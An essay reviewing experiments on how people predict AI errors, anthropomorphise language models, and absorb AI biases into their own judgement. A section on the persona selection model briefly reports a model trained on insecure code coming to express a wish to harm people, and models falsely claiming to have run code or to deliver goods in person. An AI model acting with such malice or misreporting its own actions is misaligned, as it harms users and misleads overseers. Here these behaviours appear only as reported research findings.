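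4(1 − q) − 16q = 4 − 20q

so players should accept only when q is below 20%. The table applies this to the four versions.

| Chance of error if the object fits the pattern | Chance of error if it doesn't | Average gain from accepting when it doesn't fit | Did players learn when to accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Yes, with more difficulty |
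| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Hardly at all |

In the last version, only about half of the players chose the better option, and that share barely rose over time. Errors on both sides of the boundary probably made the pattern harder to find. But players also had less reason to act on it, because even a player who knew the pattern perfectly would have gained only one cent on average by accepting an answer. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

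Bansal and colleagues conclude that people can get different results from two equally accurate systems if one system's errors are easier to learn. They suggest that developers should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system if its errors are more predictable. This supports premise 1, that foreseeing a machine's errors improves people's work with it. But the game made this result almost certain, because a player who expected an error could always get the correct answer by pressing a button.

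Marvin's errors depended on a few properties that players could see and name. This may be why the players learned from feedback, while Bos and colleagues' participants hardly did. So Mueller's proposal to train users with examples of a system's failures would probably work best when people can easily describe those failures.

### A formula on the screen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people work better with a model when they can see its rules. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of apartments with help from a simple model. In its shortest form, the model was

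price = fixed amount + $350,000 × bathrooms + fixed rate × square feet

Some people saw these numbers, while others saw only the model's inputs and the price it predicted. The researchers also varied whether the model appeared to use two properties of the apartment or eight. With one exception, they chose apartments for which all versions gave the same price, so any difference between groups came from the model's presentation.

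In the first experiment, people guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-property formula were the best at guessing the model's price. Their average error was up to $129,000 smaller than that of other groups, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average. People who saw the eight-property formula were the worst, even though they could have calculated the answer from it, so showing the formula helped only when it was short.

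Being able to predict the model didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where its estimates were better than theirs. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in only 726 square feet, which the model clearly overpriced at $1.5 million. More surprisingly, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this price than people who couldn't. Those with the two-property version, who understood the model best, estimated $1.48 million on average.

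The formula contained a strong clue that the prediction was wrong. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment, so the two extra bathrooms accounted for $700,000, almost half of the predicted price. But people could calculate the model's prediction correctly without asking whether a third bathroom in a tiny apartment was worth $350,000.

People could predict the model better and correct it less because these are separate tasks. The formula helps people bring their prediction p close to the model's answer m. To catch a mistake, they have to notice that m is far from the true price. They don't know the true price, so they need a reasonably good estimate of their own, o, that doesn't depend on m.

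This difference hardly matters in the lizard example, because the person can see that the picture shows an animal. If they correctly predict the label "plant", they also know that the classifier will be wrong. But few people can tell what an apartment sold for from its description. Reasoning from the machine's perspective is therefore enough to reveal its errors when people already know the right answer, but when they are unsure, they can mistake an accurate prediction of the machine's output for an accurate estimate of the truth.

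The first experiment may have encouraged this confusion. When people gave their own estimate of the price, they could still see their guess of the model's price and may have used it as a starting point. Those who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would take the odd layout into account, so they guessed that it would predict a lower price. This assumption was wrong and looks like projection, but it gave them a better starting point than an accurate prediction would have.

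A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave similar results. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, then revised their estimates. People who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the mistake. They had already formed their own opinion of the strange apartment, and the screen now showed their earlier estimate.

The fourth experiment removed the step in which people guessed the model's price. People who saw the formula were still worse at correcting large mistakes, so starting from a guess couldn't be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers on the screen also drew attention away from the apartment. When they added a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone corrected the mistakes better, and the difference between the groups disappeared.

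A small preliminary test suggests that the formula can also affect people's judgement before the model gives its answer. People priced each apartment, saw the model's price, revised their own and went on to the next. Those who could see the two-property formula made first estimates closer to the model's prices. The researchers suspect that these people had absorbed the formula and started to use it themselves. If they did so without meaning to, this is judgement shift. Using the formula would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were, and made them worse for the one with three bathrooms.

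The red message worked because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. Even with the message, people who saw the formula were no better at correcting the mistakes than people who didn't, so there is no sign that they used the formula to find out what had gone wrong. The message also helped people who couldn't see how the model worked, so a similar warning might help users of systems that have no readable rules.

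## Predicting the failures of language models

A large language model has no short formula that users could read, so they have to judge it by its answers. They ask a few questions, see which ones it gets right, and decide what else to trust it with. Researchers disagree about whether people judge a model better when they think of it as a machine or as a kind of person.

### From one answer to the next

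In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how people infer from one answer how a model will do on another question. People make the same kind of inference about one another. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives an example in which you might expect a friend who is finicky about other people's grammar to be good at constructing sentences too.

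In each trial of Vafa and colleagues' survey, a person read a test question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The person then saw how a model had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The survey didn't name the models. It used questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles, and produced 18,972 examples.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates at all, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the right one about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the model's answer had been right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise their estimates more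 often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, if a model correctly answers an easy question about colour, people's estimate for a hard chemistry question hardly changes, but if it gets the easy question wrong, they are more likely to revise that estimate.

This kind of reasoning could mislead people about Meta's Llama-2 model. In one example, the model correctly tracked soccer players who swapped positions. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer an almost identical question, but it got that question wrong.

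To compare models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's estimates matched each model's results. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is a person's estimate of the chance of success, the score for one question is

y × b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

α measures how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The researchers averaged the scores and divided by the highest total the model could have earned. When both mistakes counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.569. When α was 99, which suits someone who uses a model only if they are at least 99% sure it will be right, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

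The numbers support this only weakly. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model's wrong answers. Both scores mean that people gave those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The researchers estimated the difference between the models, about one percentage point, from 500 pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of people's estimates. Dividing by the highest possible total also removes GPT-4's main advantage, which is that it made fewer mistakes.

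GPT-4's two scores suggest a different problem, that people who had seen one earlier answer could barely tell which questions it would get right. If it answered about 80% of the questions correctly, the scores imply that people's average estimate was just over 60% both for the questions it got right and for those it got wrong. The two questions in most pairs had little to do with each other, so the earlier answer often couldn't help, but a user who tries out a chatbot on a few unrelated questions is in much the same position.

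### Hard for people, easy for the model

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested one way people might mispredict a language model's failures. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and defined each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and did about as well on those most people failed as on those nearly everyone solved.

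The researchers then asked each of 911 people to estimate ChatGPT's chances on ten of the problems. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But they misjudged where ChatGPT would fail, expecting a success rate of about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

People assumed that ChatGPT would fail more often on problems that seemed difficult to them. This assumption helps somewhat in predicting the errors of image classifiers, but it did not help with ChatGPT on school mathematics. People would have predicted its errors more accurately by giving every problem the same estimate.

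People's sense of difficulty also affected what they learned from ChatGPT's results. When they saw it solve a problem that 80% of adults fail, they raised their estimate of its chance of solving another problem by about 11 percentage points more than when they saw it solve one that 10% fail. A failure on the easier problem lowered their estimate by about five points more than a failure on the harder one. Dreyfuss and Raux explain this with the ability model, in which each solver has a single level of ability and every solver finds the same problems hard. Someone who can solve hard problems should then be able to solve easy ones, so failing an easy one suggests low ability. School tests rely on similar assumptions about pupils.

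To see whether this affects real use, the researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

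Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction, because most of Dewey's answers are very useful. The experiment shows that parents judged the chatbot by how human its mistakes were. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on whether a chatbot that makes strange mistakes also makes more mistakes, which the experiment didn't measure.

People may be getting used to AI failing at easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* found no significant difference in how much people relied on an AI tool when it failed at easy tasks rather than hard ones, though this did affect how well they expected the tool to perform. An exploratory analysis found an effect of task difficulty mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Perhaps the others had already heard that AI can fail at easy tasks. If so, they knew something that ChatGPT's first users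 didn't, but they couldn't use it to predict which easy tasks an AI would fail.

### Forecasting a model's choices

People also project their preferences onto language models. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 people make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted GPT-4o's average choices on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the true average.

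| Choice | People's own average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet out of 100 at poor odds | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess (0 to 100) | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In eight of the nine problems, people's average prediction for GPT-4o fell between their own average choice and GPT-4o's, but only 8% to 20% of the way toward GPT-4o's. The exception was the bet at poor odds, where people expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than they did, although it bet much less. The small shifts in the right direction look like the adjustment that Epley and colleagues found, in which people start from their own view and stop adjusting too early. But He and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and people could also have thought that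 GPT-4o was built to imitate human choices.

Individuals also projected their own choices onto GPT-4o. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more. People did this even for a version of the problem they had not faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Another 300 people predicted other participants' choices and projected about as much. Their predictions were much more accurate, since projection works fairly well when the other party really is similar.

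Experience with AI tools didn't measurably reduce projection or improve people's predictions. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gets no feedback on how it would bet tokens, so it isn't clear that their experience should have helped. GPT-4o had to choose without writing out any reasoning, and a newer model that reasons first might choose differently.

He and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that projection can leave users worse off when an AI improves. Suppose someone has to choose a number, and their best guess is typically off by 10. Investigating properly would take too much effort, but they could let an AI choose, and the AI is always off by 60. They should guess. But if they perceive only 15% of the AI's error, they think it is off by 9 and let it choose. If the AI were worse and always off by 70, they would perceive an error of 10.5 and make the better decision to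 guess for themselves.

### Reasoning from next-word prediction

The case for thinking of a language model as a machine starts with its training. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained this way should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

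One of McCoy and colleagues' tasks was to decode a simple cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "mat" becomes "nbu" and "vat" becomes "wbu". A person decoding letter by letter would find "the cat sat on the vat" as easy as "the cat sat on the mat". But a language model has seen the "mat" sentence, or ones like it, far more often. A user who knew McCoy and colleagues' argument could predict that the model is more likely to fail on the "vat" sentence, and might even guess that it will write "mat" instead.

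Consistent with the theory, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The machine-perspective reasoning behind this prediction requires only one fact about the model's training and no knowledge of its features.

The theory explains GPT-4's errors better than it helps a user predict them, though. Suppose there are ten likely messages and ten unlikely ones. A user who expects GPT-4 to succeed on the likely messages and fail on the unlikely ones would make 13.8 correct predictions out of 20 on average. A user who has only noticed that GPT-4 is bad at ciphers, and so predicts failure every time, would make 13.6. The theory would be more useful for prediction on a task where the model usually succeeds when the answer is likely and usually fails when it is unlikely.

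In 2024, McCoy and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, particularly on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. It still did better with likely answers than with unlikely ones, and wrote less reasoning to reach the likely ones. A user who learned the theory in 2023 and kept applying it would therefore have predicted more and more errors that didn't happen, even though the tendency it describes remained.

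Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, argue that researchers also have trouble thinking of language models as machines. They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing these models in human terms is common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind these terms are often useful, but examine five that may hold research back, including that models must use natural language to reason and that researchers should evaluate them with tests originally meant for humans.

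The second assumption resembles the ability model that misled Dreyfuss and Raux's participants. An exam can leave out the easy material because a person who passes the hard part has almost certainly mastered the rest. That inference is based on experience with people, and a language model's exam results alone can't support it.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues built *Humanity's First Exam* to test models directly on easy questions. They wrote questions that were simple to explain, needed only common sense or perception, and would make a leading model's failure seem absurd. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. They included only questions that at least one of the models they tested got wrong, so the exam can't show how often models fail at easy questions in general.

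Even the researchers sometimes misjudged what people find easy. They gave 315 of their questions to four people each, and on 64 questions at least two of the four got the answer wrong. On the 136 questions that passed this and other checks, 91% of people's individual answers were right. The best five models scored higher on a single try, though they also had to answer three variants of each question, which people did not.

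Those five models averaged 86% when they had to give 16 correct answers in a row, four to each version of a question. If a model is right 97% of the time, about what the five managed on a single try, and its errors are scattered at random, it should get all 16 right only 61% of the time:

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61

The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain groups of questions. A model that keeps failing at the same kinds of questions has an error boundary that users could learn, even if it is blurred.

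That boundary is hard to find. As calculated earlier, if a model is right 97% of the time, predicting an error from a cue beats the always-right baseline only if the cue is more than about 32 times as common among the model's errors as among its correct answers. The presence of a picture is too weak a cue, even though most of the errors in the exam involve visual perception. Because 58% of the questions have pictures, pictures would be less than twice as common among the errors as among the correct answers even if every error fell on a question with one. A user would need a much narrower description, such as "pictures in which the model has to follow an arrow through a crowd of objects", and would have to see many failures to discover it.

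### The assistant as a character

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, recommends the opposite approach. In his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024), he advises people to think of an AI as an alien person rather than a human-built machine. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, but argues that chatbots, unlike ordinary software, don't do the same thing every time, and that people who treat them like a colleague tend to get better work out of them. He also tells users to specify what kind of person the AI should be, such as a patient teacher or a harsh critic.

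This advice is meant to get good results, and it could do so without helping anyone predict a mistake. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offer a stronger argument in *The Persona Selection Model*. They start from the same fact as McCoy and colleagues, that language models learn to predict text. People wrote most of that text, and much of it describes people. To continue a story in which a man secretly wants the job his friend has applied for, a model has to represent what he wants and what he is likely to do. Marks and colleagues argue that models learn in this way to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

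Marks and colleagues think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model itself but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel. They predict how training will change a model by asking what sort of character would behave as shown in the training examples.

The best evidence offered for thinking of a language model as a character comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests. The model also began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who thinks of the model as a program that copies patterns would expect only bad code. But a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, so the character view predicts the wider change. It also predicts no such change when the requests explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then no sign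 of malice. Models trained on such requests did not become broadly harmful.

Other examples are false statements that models make about themselves. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop. A person in the same position might well say such things truthfully. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, describes human-like behaviour as the default result of training and adds that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

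Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they mostly use it to explain results that were already known. The account may also become less accurate as training changes. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter describes a rival account in which large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, distort the existing character instead of selecting a new one. A user who predicts a distorted character's behavior by imagining an ordinary person will make mistakes, and has no obvious way to tell how distorted the character is.

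The character view is less opposed to the machine view than it appears, because Marks and colleagues reach it by reasoning from how developers build the machine, and only then recommend thinking about a person. In the terms used here, machine-perspective reasoning leads them to conclude that cognitive anthropomorphism will be effective. A user who simply assumes that a chatbot thinks like them may make the same prediction, but won't know when to stop relying on it.

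### A chess app with impossible positions

The two views differ on a failure that Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. They asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising three chess endgames, each of them winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of good code, including a board with draggable pieces, but they couldn't do the task reliably, most often because the endgames were invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which is impossible in a legal game.

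Someone who thinks of the model as a person would probably have expected the reverse, because a novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces move but would at least try out the endgames. A person who could do the hard part but didn't check the easy part would seem very odd, and Mineault and colleagues call the failure "alien". They argue that models lack some of the mental abilities behind human behaviour, such as monitoring one's own work, so people's intuitions about how models will generalize are badly wrong.

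McCoy and colleagues' argument may explain why the code was better than the chess. Code for dragging objects around a screen appears in many programs, so a model is likely to produce the correct text. But moving one piece by one square can make a chess position illegal without making it look unusual. A user who reasoned this way could have predicted that the positions needed checking.

But that is easy to say afterwards. The application had already loaded a chess library that could test whether a position was legal, and programmers often write such tests, so the same reasoning could have led a user to expect the model to include one. The person view is just as flexible, because many human programmers deliver work they haven't tested. A user who imagined a hurried freelancer instead of a careful one would have predicted the failure correctly. Neither view gives users a way to choose between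 these predictions before the result is known.

The character view and the machine view may suit different kinds of failure. Evidence for the character view mostly concerns how an assistant presents itself and how training changes its conduct, while evidence for the machine view concerns which tasks it gets wrong. Imagining a person might help a user predict whether a chatbot will claim to have checked its work, but to predict whether the work is correct, the user might do better to ask how common that kind of answer is in the text the model learned from. No experiment has tested this division on users. The table shows how far researchers have tested the separate claims.

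| Claim | Evidence from models | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| People expect a model to find hard what people find hard | ChatGPT 3.5 did not | Yes, for school mathematics |
| People expect a model to share their preferences | GPT-4o did not | Yes, for economic choices |
| Models do worse when the right answer is unlikely text | Yes, for GPT-4 and o1 | None on whether knowing this improves predictions |
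| Assistants behave like human characters | Partly, mostly from known results | None on whether knowing this improves predictions |
| Models fail in ways that people wouldn't expect | Yes, in selected examples | Argued from examples; few people made predictions in advance |

### Morgan and the black box

The closest thing to a direct comparison is another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, which varied how human an AI seemed. For each of 60 mathematics problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level, participants chose whether a random person or an AI should solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of each kind. People solved 78% of the easier problems and 23% of the harder ones, so the best policy was to give the easier problems to people and the harder ones to the AI.

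The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if typed live. For the others, they called it a "black box" and avoided wording that suggested a person. At the end, all participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

| Final choice | Expected successes out of 20 | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
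|---|---|---|---|
| People for easier, AI for harder | 14.4 | 55% | 73% |
| AI for everything | 13.2 | 34% | 15% |
| People for everything, or AI for the easier problems only | 10.1 or 8.9 | 11% | 12% |

When the AI was presented as a black box rather than in human terms, fewer people gave it every problem and more chose the best policy. Dreyfuss and Raux think the human presentation encouraged people to assume that an AI that was good at hard problems must also be good at easy ones. People who saw the black box judged its success on each kind separately.

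An earlier, larger run of the experiment, with 309 people, makes this less certain. The black box again reduced the share of people who gave the AI everything, but it did not increase the share who chose the best policy, so some people must have switched to one of the other two options, which are considerably worse. The researchers think these people hadn't realized which set of problems was harder, so they labelled the sets by school level for the second run. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the benefit depends on a label that users of a real chatbot seldom have.

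The black box also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general, and they assigned it fewer problems before the final choice. The effect on that choice remained after the researchers controlled for people's initial estimates of the AI's ability, so a lower starting opinion doesn't seem to explain all of it.

Calling something a black box doesn't tell people how it works. The experiment therefore tested what happens when people rely less on the idea of a person, not whether they can reason from a machine's workings. People probably did better because they could read the record of successes and failures more accurately without a person in mind. Zhou and Firestone's participants, who were told to think like a machine, had no such record, and the instruction didn't measurably help them.

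Outside experiments, people switch between views of language models. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students who worked at a large American university, all but one of whom used language models. The students alternated between treating the model as a tool and as something like a person, depending on which risk they were dealing with. Viana and colleagues cite research suggesting that people forgive a system's errors more readily when they see it as a social actor that can make mistakes. That would give users a reason to think of a chatbot as a person even when doing so makes their predictions worse, because it makes an unreliable tool easier to keep using.

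## When people's own judgements move toward the machine's

Premise 6 is that the harm to people's own judgement is acceptable. The baseball experiment gave a reason to doubt this, but it couldn't show that the people who mislabelled more photographs had moved toward the classifier's judgement. Other experiments come closer to showing such a shift, because they compare people's mistakes with the machine's or measure people's answers before and after they work with a machine.

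Suppose a trainee who reads X-rays alongside a classifier starts to call more of them diseased, as the classifier does. The trainee may be deferring, giving the classifier's answer instead of their own. They may have learned something true, such as that a certain faint shadow is an early sign of disease. They may have absorbed a bias and now see disease in healthy lungs that the classifier mislabels. Or they may be trying to appear cautious because they think a program that grades trainees rewards caution. The table shows how a researcher could tell these explanations apart.

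| What the trainee is doing | When the classifier's answers disappear | Effect on the trainee's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring | The trainee's old answers return | None |
| Learning correctly | The change remains | Improves |
| Absorbing a bias | The change remains | Falls where the classifier is wrong |
| Presenting themselves | The change lasts while they think the program is grading them | None on what they privately think |

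Absorbing a bias and learning both count as judgement shift if the trainee doesn't intend the change. Deferring and self-presentation don't count, because they leave the trainee's own view unchanged.

### Sadder faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated people's deference to a machine from changes in their own judgement by asking for their own answer first. People saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad.

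Fifty people who did this alone answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network on their 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets. Training can exaggerate a small bias when the examples are inconsistent. If the examples contain no pattern, a network makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer. A network trained on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", answered "more sad" every time.

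Another 50 people judged 150 sets alone and then 300 with the network. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. They deferred to the network on about a third of the sets where it disagreed with them. But their first answers changed too. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone and 61.4% of the time in the last 50 sets with the network. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they can't have been copying it.

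People who saw other people's answers didn't change in this way, but those answers were also less biased than the network's. Glickman and Sharot therefore ran two more versions in which they misled participants about the source.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
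| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | No significant change | No significant change |

Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that the answers came from an AI contributed to the shift.

It is less clear what people learned. They may have come to see the faces as sadder, or learned that "more sad" was usually the answer and given it whenever they were unsure. Either change would make them agree with the network more often, but in the second case they wouldn't have adopted its way of judging faces. People also had reason to take some notice of the network, which was right about 66% of the sets, compared with 63% for the people whose answers it had learned from.

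In another of their experiments, which measured accuracy as well as bias, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with three programs in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates that were about 25 points too high on average, and one made equally large errors in both directions. With the biased program, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high on average, compared with 0.6 when they worked alone. With the accurate program, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up experiments in which people worked with a single program for longer.

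The biased program didn't make people less accurate. Their average error with it was 14.7 points, about the same as when they worked alone. Their estimates already varied so much that a lean of two or three points barely changed the average error, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed the shift. The participants seem to have missed it too. They thought the accurate program had influenced them much more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. This suggests that at least part of the shift was unintended.

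### After the machine has gone

Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether the shift would last. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, removed the AI partway through and tested whether people kept making its mistakes.

Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For some participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and for the others the rule was reversed. A supposed AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but was wrong about all ten samples with 40% dark cells. People could easily have spotted these errors, since those who worked without the AI got about 94% of the same samples right.

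The table shows how often people misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells in two experiments, each with about 200 people.

| Experiment | Group | Errors in first phase | Errors in second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

Deferring to the AI could explain the errors people made while its labels were on the screen, but not the error rates of 18% and 33% after the labels were removed. Tiredness doesn't explain them either, because people got almost all the samples with 60% dark cells right, and those are just as hard to judge. Almost all their mistakes matched the AI's, which is the evidence of judgement shift that the baseball experiment lacked. People who first did the task alone made as many errors as the others once the AI appeared, so practice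 didn't protect them.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have stopped looking carefully while they had help and been slow to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI, for example that 40% dark cells is enough for a positive result. Careless looking should have caused errors on the samples with 60% dark cells too, so a new rule seems more likely. It would also explain why, in the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI followed its bias more often on five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the original rule couldn't settle. On average, they classified 3.7 of the five in the direction of the bias, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet seen the AI.

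Some people may have adopted the new rule on purpose because they believed a medical AI knew better than the instructions. That would be misplaced trust rather than judgement shift in the strict sense. In the second experiment, people who made more of these errors rated the AI as more accurate, but the third experiment found no such relationship. About 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, so noticing them was evidently not enough to prevent the effect.

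Warning people directly about AI errors helps somewhat. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. With the AI present, these students misclassified 13% of the misleading samples, compared with 29% for students who were told nothing about its accuracy. After the AI was removed, the figures were 7% and 19%, but this difference was not statistically reliable. In a later experiment, people who had read a general warning still made more errors than people who had worked without AI.

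The students who received no figure also estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice the most. They apparently didn't use their sense of how often it was wrong to question individual answers.

All of these participants were students or online workers who had learned an invented task a few minutes earlier. Experienced doctors might be harder to influence. But Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria and adopted them. If so, this is a real example of cognitive mechanomorphism, though a single case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

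### Presenting oneself to a program

People also change their answers when they think a program is judging them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those told it would be an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.0 compared with 5.6) and less intuitive (4.2 compared with 4.8) than those told it would be a person.

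People seem to do this because they believe AI gives more weight to analysis than to feeling. In a later study, people ranked eight of their own attributes to win a place in a real pool of research participants, and again ranked analytical ones higher when an algorithm was assessing them. The effect disappeared when the researchers first asked people to write why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. It reversed when people had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition.

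These people were predicting what a machine would reward, which is a simple form of reasoning from a machine's perspective. But they relied on a general idea of AI and knew nothing about the specific program. Little evidence suggests that they came to see themselves differently, either. In one study, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and those who switched from an AI assessor to a human one presented themselves as less analytical the second time.

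Self-presentation may still change who gets a job. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only people who scored above 6 for analytical approach, 27% of participants would qualify only when an AI assessed them. Some of these people would probably have crossed that threshold anyway, since answers to the same questions vary from one session to the next.

A broader hypothesis is that regular contact with machines makes people behave more like them. The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* describes a theoretical framework in which customers mirror service robots that imitate people, often without realizing it, a result termed "robotoid humanness". If this is right, people who often talk to such systems should become more predictable. The studies of conversation showed that people copy a computer's words,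 but this doesn't mean they become more predictable in general.

The closest evidence comes from *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), in which an AI repeatedly predicted the choices of 201 people in a game with two boxes. In the usual version, a player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that holds a small sum. The closed box contains a large sum only if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. The AI's accuracy rose over time when it always predicted that people would take both boxes, but stayed about the same when it always predicted that they would take only the closed one.

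Repeated predictions can make people more predictable, which the paper calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. But with the usual rewards, an AI that always predicts "both" always leaves the closed box empty, so anyone who notices has a good reason to take both boxes. People can therefore become easier to predict without becoming more like a machine.

### Imagining another mind

Research on how people imagine one another suggests how their judgements might also shift toward a machine's. In *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) asked 185 people to rate how they had felt at various events in their lives, such as receiving good news. Participants then imagined how someone else would feel at some of these events, and rated their own memories again. Their second ratings were closer to those they had given the other person. When that person was a friend they considered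 similar to themselves, the average gap between the two sets of ratings shrank from 11.3 points to 9.3. When it was "the average American", the gap shrank from 22.9 to 22.0.

Meyer and colleagues think this happens because people use what they know about themselves to imagine others. Recalling a memory makes it easier to alter, so details of the imagined person can get mixed into it. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (2022) found that the change lasted at least 48 hours.

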